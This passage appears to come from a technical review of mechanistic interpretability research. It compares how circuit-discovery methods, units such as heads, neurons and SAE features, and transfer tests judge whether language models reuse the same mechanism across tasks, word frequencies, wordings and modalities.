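The word "neuron" also refers to more than one unit. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library that can score whole components or single neurons with the same command. By default, its neurons in an MLP block are the numbers that the block reads from and writes to the residual stream, similar to the neurons in Hanna and colleagues' comparison of tasks. An option switches to the hidden values inside the block, which Li and Subramani use. Gemma-2-2B has 59,904 MLP neurons under the default definition and 239,616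 under the other, so two studies of "neuron circuits" may be counting different things.

### Features behave much like neurons

Superposition might explain the low reuse of neurons, in which case features should recur across prompts more reliably. Li and Subramani tested this on Gemma-2-2B with the public Gemma Scope SAEs for the residual stream. Only features whose activation differs between the clean and corrupted prompts get a score. This left 10,700 to 31,100 features per prompt, of which they kept the top 10%.

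| Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG | Components | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 91% to 100% | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Specificity gap, as a share of the intact model's accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Average size of a task's circuit | about 23 | 2,242 | 226 |

Features were only slightly more consistent than neurons, and most of the difference came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% for neurons to 41% for features. On Boolean logic and the two ARC sets, reuse was between 2% and 5%. SAEs with four times as many features gave about the same reuse on the three tasks where Li and Subramani tried them.

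The two units were also about equally specific. Removing a task's own feature circuit eliminated all of the model's accuracy on addition, and 55% to 72% of it on the colour question and the two ARC sets. Removing another task's feature circuit lowered accuracy on these tasks by 26% to 31%. Boolean logic showed no such difference with any unit, but the model's accuracy on those true-or-false problems was only 51% before any circuit was removed, which is about chance.

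IOI also showed no gap, and two experiments help explain why. When Li and Subramani removed the 256 features that recur in at least half of the IOI prompts, the model still chose the right name every time. When they removed each prompt's own top 10% of features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20. Even a fall of 12 cuts the probability by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features encode the template of the prompt, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

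The two removals differed in size. A prompt's own top 10% is at least 1,000 features, and removing more features would do more harm in any case. The explanation is still plausible, because a feature for "Mary" can't recur in a prompt about Susan and John, while a head that copies whichever name it attends to is the same head in both. A model could therefore solve every IOI prompt in the same way and still have low feature reuse. Low consistency across features may reflect differences in the prompts' contents as well as in the mechanisms.

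The feature test covers only one of the five models. Li and Subramani didn't train SAEs for the other four because of the cost, because separately trained SAEs can learn inconsistent features, and because other researchers had found that neuron circuits are as sparse as feature circuits.

### Shared heads as evidence of a shared algorithm

Earlier studies treated component overlap as evidence that two tasks use the same algorithm. The best-known example is *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, which compares IOI with a task about coloured objects in GPT-2 Medium. A typical prompt for the second task lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks for the colour of the pencil. The researchers found the heads involved in each task with path patching, which swaps a head's output but lets the change reach only chosen later parts of the model.

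The two circuits share 25 heads. Four others appear only in the IOI circuit and three only in the colour circuit, so the Jaccard index is 25/32, or 0.78. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, and two random sets of these sizes would score about 0.04. The researchers took this overlap and the roles of the heads as evidence that the model solves both tasks with largely the same process.

Li and Subramani object that such comparisons don't distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. Their component circuits overlap even between addition and science questions, which seem unlikely to share an algorithm. By this argument, a score of 0.78 means little without the score for two unrelated tasks in the same model, measured with the same method.

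However, the objection applies less directly to heads. The colour study left MLP blocks out of its circuits, and MLP blocks make up most of the overlap that Li and Subramani report. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits of all six tasks share 17 components, only three of which are heads. The colour study also cites a circuit for choosing a year later than a given year, which shares essentially no heads or behaviours with the IOI circuit. That control is weak because it comes from separate work on GPT-2 small, a smaller model. The edge comparison by Hanna and colleagues is a stronger control, since it found IOI, a colour task and the box task clearly more alike than most pairs of tasks.

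The heads play similar but not identical roles in the two tasks. In both, some heads detect a repeated word (in the colour task, the object that the question mentions again), and "mover" heads copy the answer. Between these steps, IOI relies on inhibition heads, which steer the mover heads' attention away from certain positions. The colour task instead relies on "content gatherer" heads, which collect information about the object in question and steer the mover heads' attention towards certain positions. The inhibition heads were active in the colour task but slightly unhelpful.

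### Reuse as real shared machinery

Li and Subramani also answer their own objection. They had assumed that circuits for different tasks should be distinct, but training may instead produce general-purpose parts that serve many tasks. If so, these shared parts would be a real finding about the model and might help explain why it can apply familiar operations to new material.

An experiment in the colour study supports this reply. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours in the question, but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time. The researchers forced three inhibition heads and one "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to, to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The mover heads also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit.

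The researchers had to specify which colours were wrong for the heads, so the experiment doesn't show that the model solves both tasks in the same way. The negative mover head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, which is unsurprising for a head that lowers the score of the tokens it attends to. The inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5%, which is more informative because they work mainly through the mover heads. The connection between the inhibition heads and the mover heads exists in the model and works in the colour task, even though the unmodified model doesn't make good use of it there.

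The three heads common to all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B also look like general-purpose parts. Head 10 in layer 4 mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, which is usually a sign that a head is idle. Head 18 in layer 15 attends to whatever the task is about: the digits in addition, the true and false values in Boolean logic and the names in IOI. Head 21 in layer 9 attends to the answer labels in the multiple-choice tasks. Li and Subramani looked at only 16 prompts per task and didn't analyse the 14 shared MLP blocks, so these findings are preliminary.

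### One head with different signals

A head shared by two tasks may attend to digits in one and names in the other. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, a method that identifies the information that makes a head attend where it does. It does this for a single prompt, using one run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

The method starts from a head's attention score, the number that determines how strongly position $d$ attends to position $s$. If $x^d$ and $x^s$ are the vectors in the residual stream at the two positions, and the matrix $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key weights, the score is

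$$x^{d\top}\Omega\,x^s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x^{d\top}u_k)(v_k^\top x^s)$$

The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition of $\Omega$, which splits the score into one term for each pair of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$, weighted by $\sigma_k$. A pair adds a lot to the score when both vectors have large components along their directions. A signal is what one earlier component wrote along one of these directions. ACC++ ranks the signals by how much they contribute to the head's attention and removes them in order, largest first, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the edges of the circuit, and ACC++ then repeats the analysis for the heads that wrote them.

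An edge in this circuit specifies a direction as well as two components, so two prompts that send different information between the same components don't share an edge.

This only helps if the singular directions correspond to something the model uses. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) found that these directions align with features in a small artificial model whose features are known, and proved that they do in simplified cases. The true features of GPT-2 and Pythia are unknown, so for those models Franco et al. could only test an indirect prediction of the theory, which held.

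The ACC++ study applied the method to IOI prompts with two name orders and 15 wordings. In the ABBA order, the answer is the person named first, so "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" should be completed with "Justin". In the BABA order, the answer is the person named second. The study computed the Jaccard distance between the circuits of every pair of prompts and grouped similar circuits.

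In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed many smaller groups based on wording. A change of wording can therefore change the mechanism in one model but not in another, even on the same prompts. The distances within a group show how much circuits vary when the template stays the same, so this comparison needs no separate ceiling.

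Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small is one of the heads that copy the answer in IOI, and it does so for both name orders. But the signals it receives at the last token point in very different directions for the two orders, with a negative cosine similarity. In a BABA prompt about Jack and Kelly, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the copying head picks out the name with that mark. This can't work for ABBA prompts, where the answer comes first, so there the head relies on more general cues about parallel or repeated structure. A count of shared heads would include this head in both circuits and would not show the difference. That difference may help explain why the common core that Chen and colleagues found in IOI circuits was no longer needed when they searched each template separately.

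The evidence that the signals differ is stronger than the evidence about what they mean. A language model described each signal from texts in which that signal is strong. The descriptions fit those texts better than random ones for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal, so these circuits leave out a large part of the computation.

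The earlier finding that mGPT's IOI circuits group by language within each template also came from ACC++. In mGPT, two languages' circuits differ more the further apart the languages are, with a correlation of 0.83 for syntactic distance and 0.88 for distance in family relationship. Gemma-2-2B gave similar values, although four languages make only six pairs.

### Features across prompts and wordings

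Features of a cross-layer transcoder should in principle be the best unit for seeing whether a reworded question uses the same mechanism. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, set out to measure this in Gemma-2-2B. They wrote five differently worded prompts for each of 97 items from four subjects, such as cities in US states and characters in books. Each prompt calls for a fact, such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. They compared the features in the attribution graphs.

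| Subject | Jaccard index | Early layers | Late layers | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 1,225 |
| Authors of books | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 210 |
| Founders of companies | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 91 |
| Painters | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 66 |

All four averages are well above chance. Birardi and Paulo present them as overlap between phrasings, but the scores seem to compare different items, such as Dallas and Oakland. Fifty states form exactly 1,225 pairs, and the other counts match the number of pairs among 21, 14 and 12 items. The lower overlap in late layers also fits this reading, because a feature that promotes "Austin" has no use in a prompt whose answer is "Sacramento". Comparisons between different items can't show how much rewording alone changes a circuit.

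How similar the Dallas and Oakland graphs appear depends heavily on how features are counted. They share 119 features that Birardi and Paulo's method labels identically, and these carry about half the total influence in each graph. Another 29 appear in both graphs under different labels, mostly "say Austin" in one and "say Sacramento" in the other. Such a feature might stand for naming any state capital, in which case it does the same job in both. This pair is also more alike than about 93% of the pairs of states.

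Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, compared feature graphs across prompts that share a concept instead of a question. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a concept such as toxicity or sentiment from the residual stream, and built attribution graphs that explain the probe's score instead of the next token. The graphs for 100 prompts differed at the periphery but shared a core. The features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. They conclude that many different circuits converge on one core.

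The ratio is less impressive than it sounds, since most features appear in very few graphs, and a feature has to appear fairly often before it can predict anything. The prompts also differ in content, not just in wording. Most importantly, a feature can be common because of something the prompts share other than the concept. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews. Palit and colleagues think it detects the kind of text, not the sentiment. The recurring features in Li and Subramani's IOI circuits also seem to mark the template, while other features determine the name.

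## Experiments that test whether a structural difference changes the computation

A transfer test can show whether the parts in which two circuits differ matter to the computation, which an overlap score can't. The test runs the circuit found in one condition on prompts from another. If the circuit still reproduces most of the model's behaviour, the parts it lacks aren't necessary for that behaviour in the second condition.

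In 2024, Hanna and colleagues argued that researchers should run this test instead of relying on overlap. They extracted circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small and ran each one on all the other tasks. Transfer correlated with both node overlap (0.86) and edge overlap (0.83), but moderate overlap predicted transfer poorly. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a thing's category have a node Jaccard of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Two circuits for choosing a larger number, one for prices and one for number sequences, have a similar node Jaccard (0.64), and each worked well on the other's task.

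EAP's circuits for subject-verb agreement show how much a single edge can matter. EAP did not give a high score to the edge from the input embedding to the first MLP block, and its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Two circuits of that size that differ only in this edge would have a Jaccard index of about 0.999, but the one without it might not work at all.

### Copying rare and common words

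Hanna and colleagues compared different tasks, so some differences between circuits were to be expected. Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Their task is literal sequence copying. A prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth word, because it followed the five words the first time. The corrupted prompt replaces the second copy of the five words with random words, which removes the repetition.

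They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the Pile, the public text collection on which EleutherAI trained the Pythia models. Each band covers about a 3.5-fold range of frequencies and contains 703 lowercase words, with the same mix of word lengths in every band. A control condition draws from all four bands and favours the more frequent words, as ordinary text does. They extracted 75 circuits, one for each combination of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), five conditions and three separately generated sets of prompts per condition.

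Makou and colleagues extracted the circuits with ACDC, which starts from the full graph and tests its edges one at a time. It gives an edge its corrupted value and drops the edge if the model's output probabilities barely change. They set the threshold for this change on the control condition and used it for all the bands, so differences between bands can't come from different thresholds. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own band. The smallest model copies the right word on only 30% to 67% of prompts, which makes its results less reliable.

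The table gives the mean edge Jaccard between circuits from the same band and between circuits from different bands. The last column gives the chance overlap, calculated from the formula using the average circuit size.

| Model | Same band | Different bands | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.18 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.07 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.02 |
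| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.05 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.01 |

In Pythia 1.4B, if one circuit is extracted for rare words and one for common words, typically more than 60% of their combined edges appear in only one of them. Two circuits for the same frequency band differ almost as much, but someone who compared only the rare-word and common-word circuits might reasonably report two mechanisms. The gap between the two columns is only 0.013 to 0.032, though it is statistically reliable in all five models, so word frequency does influence which edges ACDC keeps.

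In the four larger models, circuits for rare words are also slightly bigger. In Pythia 1.4B, they contain 3.2% of the edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common words.

### Running each circuit on the other bands

Makou and colleagues then tested whether these differences affect what the circuits can do. They call the edges that appear in all five conditions' circuits the universal core. They measured the core's accuracy, added further edges from band $b$'s circuit, and measured accuracy again, first on prompts from $b$ and then on prompts from each of the other four conditions. Transfer efficiency is the average gain on the other conditions divided by the gain on $b$:

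$$\text{TE}(b) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{b'\neq b}\Delta_{b\to b'}}{\Delta_b}$$

Here $\Delta_b$ is the gain on $b$ and $\Delta_{b\to b'}$ is the gain on condition $b'$. A value of 1 means the added edges help every condition equally, and 0 means that on average they help only their own condition.

In Pythia 1.4B the core alone picks the right word on 12% of prompts. The added edges raise accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. Transfer efficiency is lowest in the smallest model, which is unreliable, at 81%, and is between 93% and 96% in the other three. Adding the same number of random edges raises accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

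Makou and colleagues probably added every edge in a band's circuit outside the core, including edges that two, three or four conditions share. They describe the added edges as specific to one band, meaning that no other condition's circuit contains them, but in each of the five models the gain on the same band equals the entire difference in accuracy between the core and the full circuit, to three decimal places. If they did add every edge, the experiment amounts to running each band's complete circuit on the other bands. That is still a good test of whether whole circuits are interchangeable, but it doesn't isolate the edges that only one band uses.

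A second experiment by Makou and colleagues does test those edges, by keeping only the edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions. In the four larger models, the resulting circuit closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the universal core and the full circuit, so edges found in only one or two conditions contribute almost nothing to accuracy in those models.

Circuits transfer better in one direction than the other, which the averages don't show. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits for the two lower-frequency bands are 92.1% accurate on the two higher-frequency bands, but circuits for the higher bands are only 71.7% accurate on the lower ones. The other models show the same asymmetry, with gaps of 5 to 14 points. Makou and colleagues attribute it to size, since the larger circuits for rare words contain most of the edges in the smaller circuits for common words. A circuit for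 common words therefore can't fully replace one for rare words, even though average transfer is high.

Circuits also do slightly better on their own band, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to how they remove edges, because it is no longer significant when they set removed edges to zero or to an average value. This evidence is weak. With zero values, the three largest models can hardly do the task, so there is almost no accuracy to compare. With average values, the advantage in those three models is larger, at 5 to 7 points, but too variable to be significant. Word frequency may therefore still have a small effect on the computation.

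Two further checks support the main result. Makou and colleagues extracted the circuits again with EAP-IG, which chose quite different edges (a Jaccard index of 0.28 to 0.60 with the ACDC circuits), and the advantage on the same band was never more than 4.6 points. They also swapped the residual stream at the last position between two prompts. In all models except the smallest, the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time, whether or not that prompt came from the same band. However, the swaps were in late layers, where the model may already have computed the answer.

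They use the term phantom specialization for circuits that differ in structure but not in function, and they attribute the pattern to redundancy. If a model has several routes that work equally well, ACDC has to keep some and drop others, and small differences between prompts can change which ones it keeps. As this explanation predicts, edges found in only one band tend to rank near the cut-off when EAP-IG scores them. Redundancy could also explain Chen and colleagues' pairs of circuits with few shared edges, and researchers have found many valid circuits for one function in toy networks. The results don't establish whether Pythia contains several independent routes or whether ACDC just has many ways of selecting a working subset.

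### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

The result of a transfer test depends on which connections the researcher leaves intact. Suppose a circuit contains the edge from head A to head B but not the edges from A to heads C and D. The researcher runs the clean prompt and can substitute corrupted activations.

In edge-level evaluation, only the edges in the circuit carry clean information, so B receives A's clean output while C and D receive A's corrupted output.

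In source-level evaluation, a component sends its clean output along all its outgoing edges if at least one of them is selected. Components with no selected outgoing edge send corrupted values. If A has edges to B, C and D but only the edge to B is selected, all three still receive A's clean output. The experiment therefore runs a larger circuit than the one the researcher reports.

The difference is large for the universal core:

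| Model | Core, edge-level accuracy | Core, source-level accuracy | Full circuit, edge-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.295 | 0.513 | 0.417 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.618 | 0.954 | 0.922 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.514 | 0.989 | 0.964 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.417 | 0.991 | 0.931 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.124 | 0.974 | 0.879 |

Source-level evaluation raises the core's accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest. In every model, the core scores higher at source level than the complete circuit does at edge level. A researcher who used only source-level evaluation would conclude that the core is the whole mechanism. A transfer test would show little effect from the extra edges, because they could hardly raise an accuracy of 0.97.

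Makou and colleagues say that source-level evaluation inflates accuracy. This is a fair criticism when the reported circuit is a set of edges, but for a claim about components, leaving all of their connections intact is the appropriate test. On that test, the table suggests that the components common to all the bands, with their normal connections, are nearly sufficient for copying in the four larger models. The bands' circuits differ mainly in which of those connections ACDC kept. Components were also the more stable unit when Feldhus and colleagues compared circuits from two halves of the same data.

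### The agreement replication

Makou and colleagues extracted another 75 circuits for subject-verb agreement to check that the results aren't specific to copying random words. The model chooses between "is" and "are" after a subject and an intervening noun, one singular and the other plural. Both nouns come from the same frequency band. The main comparison uses three bands in which the nouns have the same lengths.

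These circuits are small, from about 30 edges in the smallest model to 386 in the largest. Circuits from different bands had an edge Jaccard of 0.54 to 0.84, compared with 0.59 to 0.91 for circuits from the same band. In Pythia 410M, circuits were more alike across bands (0.69) than within a band (0.63). Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%, and the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered practically all of the full circuits' accuracy. One model, Pythia 410M, had a significant same-band advantage of 1.9 points.

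Two findings from the copying task did not recur. Circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry between directions reversed in four of the five models. This fits the explanation that the copying asymmetry came from circuit size. The replication did not include source-level evaluation or the swaps of internal activations.

### A control with two known rules

High transfer is informative only if the test can fail, so Makou and colleagues built a case in which two conditions were known to need different computations. They trained ten small four-layer transformers on prompts made of a cue, six random tokens and a query that repeats one of the six. With the first cue, the model has to find the query's earlier occurrence and answer with the token that came after it. With the second, it has to ignore the six tokens and look up the answer in a fixed table that it memorised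 during training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can therefore have different correct answers.

Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before extracting any circuits, Makou and colleagues checked whether the rules depended on different components. In one model, removing the attention heads in the last three layers lowered accuracy on the copying rule from 100% to 0% and left accuracy on the table rule at 100%. Removing the MLP blocks in those layers lowered accuracy on the table rule to 20% and left copying at 99%. Six models passed this check. Makou and colleagues excluded the seventh because its table rule also relied on attention.

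They ran the same extraction and transfer tests on those six models. Circuits extracted twice for the same rule had an edge Jaccard of 0.79, and each worked almost perfectly on the other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an edge Jaccard of 0.21, compared with the 0.14 expected from their sizes. Their accuracy on the other rule's prompts was 58%, where guessing gives 50%. Transfer efficiency was −6%, meaning that one rule's edges slightly lowered accuracy on the other.

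The Pythia models provide a similar but less controlled comparison. In three of them, the copying circuits were at most 2.2% accurate on the agreement prompts, and the agreement circuits failed completely on the copying prompts. Circuits in pretrained models can therefore fail the transfer test too, at least between unrelated tasks.

### What a successful transfer leaves open

The control shows that the test can separate two rules that give different answers, but not whether it can separate two algorithms that give the same answers. Transfer between the rules was bound to be poor, because a circuit that copies from the prompt will fail when the correct answer comes from a memorised table. But the concern in the copying experiment is that a model might have two ways of reaching the same correct word.

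In literal sequence copying, two different algorithms can give the right answer on every prompt in every band. One finds the earlier occurrence of the repeated words and copies the word that followed them. The other copies the word 15 positions back, which works because the target word is always 15 positions before the end of the prompt. Suppose a model contained both, and ACDC happened to keep the first for rare words and the second for common ones. The circuits would have a low Jaccard index and a transfer efficiency near 100%, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that there was one mechanism.

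Distinguishing the two algorithms takes prompts on which they give different answers. Makou and colleagues tried two such variants on Pythia 160M, though they were looking for a second copying mechanism to use as a control. In the first, they removed the ten words in the middle, so that the target is only five positions back. The model was still right on 88.4% of prompts, which a rule with a fixed distance of 15 could not achieve, and the circuit from the standard prompts was right on 88.9%. In the second, they moved the target in front of the five words. The model never predicted the target, and on 94% of prompts it predicted the word that now followed the five. Both results favour the first algorithm.

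The roles of the heads also suggest a single mechanism. Earlier research found that models copy repeated sequences with two types of head. One type attends to the preceding token. The other type, induction heads, uses the first type's output to find the earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. Both types are more common in the universal core than elsewhere, and in Pythia 1.4B the core includes all 25 heads that attend to the answer in the way induction heads do. The conclusion that copying uses one mechanism is therefore well supported, but much of the support comes from the changed prompts and the heads' behaviour, not from the transfer scores.

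Transfer can also succeed because one circuit contains two mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports an example in an instruction-tuned model. The arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.04 on IOI, and the IOI circuit had 1.06 on IOI and 0.15 on arithmetic, so by the transfer test the tasks use different mechanisms. But a circuit extracted from an equal mixture of the two kinds of prompt scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.84 on IOI. Someone who had only the mixed circuit might conclude that one mechanism does both tasks. Makou and colleagues' larger circuits for rare words could in principle transfer well for the same reason.

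Transfer tests are also limited because they measure agreement in outputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit and the full model may agree on a single input while computing very different functions. Agreement over many varied inputs is better evidence, but Makou and colleagues' prompts all have the same layout. In tests with a reference circuit, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that, of two circuits of equal size, the one that behaved worse on new inputs could have the higher faithfulness score.

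ACDC keeps or removes each edge at all prompt positions together, so the transfer test can't detect a difference between two bands that need the same edge at different tokens. Makou and colleagues checked how the importance of shared edges was spread over positions. The spread differed more between bands than between repeated extractions, but the effect, though reliable, was tiny. They didn't extract circuits with separate edges for each position.

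Makou and colleagues also did not test features. Two bands could send different signals along the same edge, as the two name orders do in the ACC++ study of IOI, and a circuit with that edge would work for both. Makou and colleagues cite that study and leave open whether circuits made of features would show the same mismatch between structure and function.

Finally, changing word frequency is a mild intervention. The rule for copying a word is the same whether the word is rare or common, so there was little reason to expect a separate mechanism. High transfer between frequency bands doesn't predict high transfer between English and Spanish, or between two output formats.

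### Images and text

A larger change of input can produce both outcomes within one circuit. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared how vision-language models answer the same question about an image and about a text, such as how many bananas appear in a picture or in a list of words. They tested five tasks on three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B). The units were attention heads and single MLP neurons, counted separately at each position in the prompt.

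They divided each circuit into three parts: the positions that hold the image or text (the data), the positions that hold the question, and the last position, where the model produces the answer. For each part they computed the Jaccard index between the image circuit and the text circuit and rescaled it:

$$J_{\text{norm}} = \frac{J - J_{\text{random}}}{1 - J_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $J_{\text{random}}$ is the index of two random circuits of the same sizes, so a normalised overlap of 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means identical circuits. The normalised overlap was almost 0 for the data parts and 38% for the answer parts. It was 12% on average for the question parts, even though the question is worded the same in both versions.

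They then replaced the question part of the text circuit with the question part of the image circuit and measured faithfulness on text prompts. They also did the reverse and averaged the two results. The upper limit was the original circuit's faithfulness, and the lower limit was the faithfulness after replacing the same part with random components.

Exchanging the question parts or the answer parts had little effect on faithfulness, but exchanging the data parts lowered it to the level of random components. The overlap scores, 12% and almost 0, are both low, so a researcher who had only those scores would probably have called the parts different in both cases. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the question and answer parts do the same job with different components, and that the models process images and text differently only while reading the data.

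The data exchange is less exact than the other exchanges. An image and a list of words don't line up position by position, so Nikankin and colleagues kept every exchanged component active at all data positions. But they treated the random components the same way, and the real components performed no better than the random ones.

A further experiment supports Nikankin and colleagues' account of the difference. Image tokens resemble the corresponding words only in the later layers, after information from them has already passed to the rest of the prompt. They copied image-token activations from later layers into earlier ones, and accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap between images and text. The same intervention on text prompts helped less in about 79% of settings, so the extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

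This study also fills a gap in Makou and colleagues' control, which used small models trained for the purpose. Here the exchange failed in large pretrained models, on the same task and between conditions that require the same answer. The earlier objection still applies to the question and answer parts, because two different algorithms for reading the question could be interchangeable on these prompts.

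### The same output from different processes

A model can also produce identical text in different ways. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, studied loops where a model repeats the same phrase over and over. They gave Pythia 1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 ordinary sentences and always took the most likely next token. The model ended in a loop 82% of the time. For each loop, they made a second prompt containing only the repeated phrase, written twice. The model continued both prompts with the same tokens, so any differences had to be in how it produced them.

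After the ordinary text, the model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the start. After the bare repetition, the probability was low at first and rose sharply around the second cycle.

Mahaut and Franzon trained a linear map that converts each attention head's output into next-token scores, then measured how strongly each head favoured the token that continues the loop over the most likely alternative. Head 4 in layer 4 and head 9 in layer 9 favoured the loop in both settings, but did so later after ordinary text. Head 12 in layer 8 favoured it only after ordinary text, and head 2 in layer 10 only after the bare repetition. Many heads contributed a little after ordinary text, whereas most contributed almost nothing after the bare repetition and a few favoured the alternative.

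They also let the model sample among its most likely tokens instead of always choosing the top one. When the prompt already contained several cycles, the model kept repeating the same phrase after a bare repetition. After ordinary text, it usually kept looping, but often with a different phrase. This difference did not appear in the original outputs, and a transfer test that scored only the most likely token could miss it.

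Makou and colleagues cite this study as an example of real specialization, but it provides weaker evidence than a transfer experiment would. Mahaut and Franzon did not extract circuits or remove any heads, so they know which heads favour the loop but not which ones the model needs. The two kinds of prompt also contain different text before the loop, which could lead a single mechanism to produce different probabilities. Two heads are common to both settings, which suggests that the processes partly overlap. Mahaut and Franzon think a few natural repetitions may trigger the same copying process that the bare repetition triggers at once. In Pythia 70M, the same two heads dominate in both settings, so the separation may be specific to larger models.

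## How far each unit reproduces when the analysis is repeated

When Makou and colleagues extracted the copying circuit three times for the same word-frequency band, 68% to 73% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for Pythia 70M, but only 21% to 27% did for Pythia 1.4B. A difference between two conditions is informative only if it is larger than the variation between repeated extractions.

Heads, edges and neurons are parts of the model itself, so a repeated analysis may select different ones but always chooses from the same set. Features come from a second network, and researchers who train that network again get a different set of units to choose from.

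### Training the same SAE again

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of one MLP block of Pythia 160M. Both SAEs trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

Feature 500 in one SAE has no particular relation to feature 500 in the other, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair the features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose found the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least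 0.7 in each.

By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its closest match in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words.

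In *Position* (2025), Song, Muhamed and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should report consistency between runs as routinely as reconstruction quality, and they measure it by the average similarity of paired decoder vectors:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,A') = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|\langle a_i,a'_j\rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a'_j\|}$$

Here $A$ and $A'$ are the two sets of $n$ decoder vectors, and $M$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. On Pythia 160M, the score reached 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest feature activations at each token and set the rest to zero.

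Many features can be unmatched even when the average similarity is 0.80. If 70% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.45, the average would be 0.80, but 30% of the features would fail the 0.7 rule. Song and colleagues also used half as many features as Paulo and Belrose and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Even so, their results show that consistency depends partly on how researchers train the SAE.

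How well a feature reproduces also depends on how often it is active. The rarest features, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. Features for a language that is rare in the SAE's training text would also be rare, so they may reproduce less well than English ones.

Features can be correct even when their consistency across runs is low. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on an artificial dataset with 80 known features. The learned features matched the true ones closely (0.95), but two runs matched each other less well (0.77) because each run used its spare features differently.

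### Stable features and stable subspaces

In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. To estimate how likely each feature of one SAE was to reappear, they counted how many of the other SAEs contained a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

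The type of SAE makes a large difference. These are the results for SAEs with 16,384 features and similar numbers of active features per token:

| SAE type | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a penalty on total activation | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
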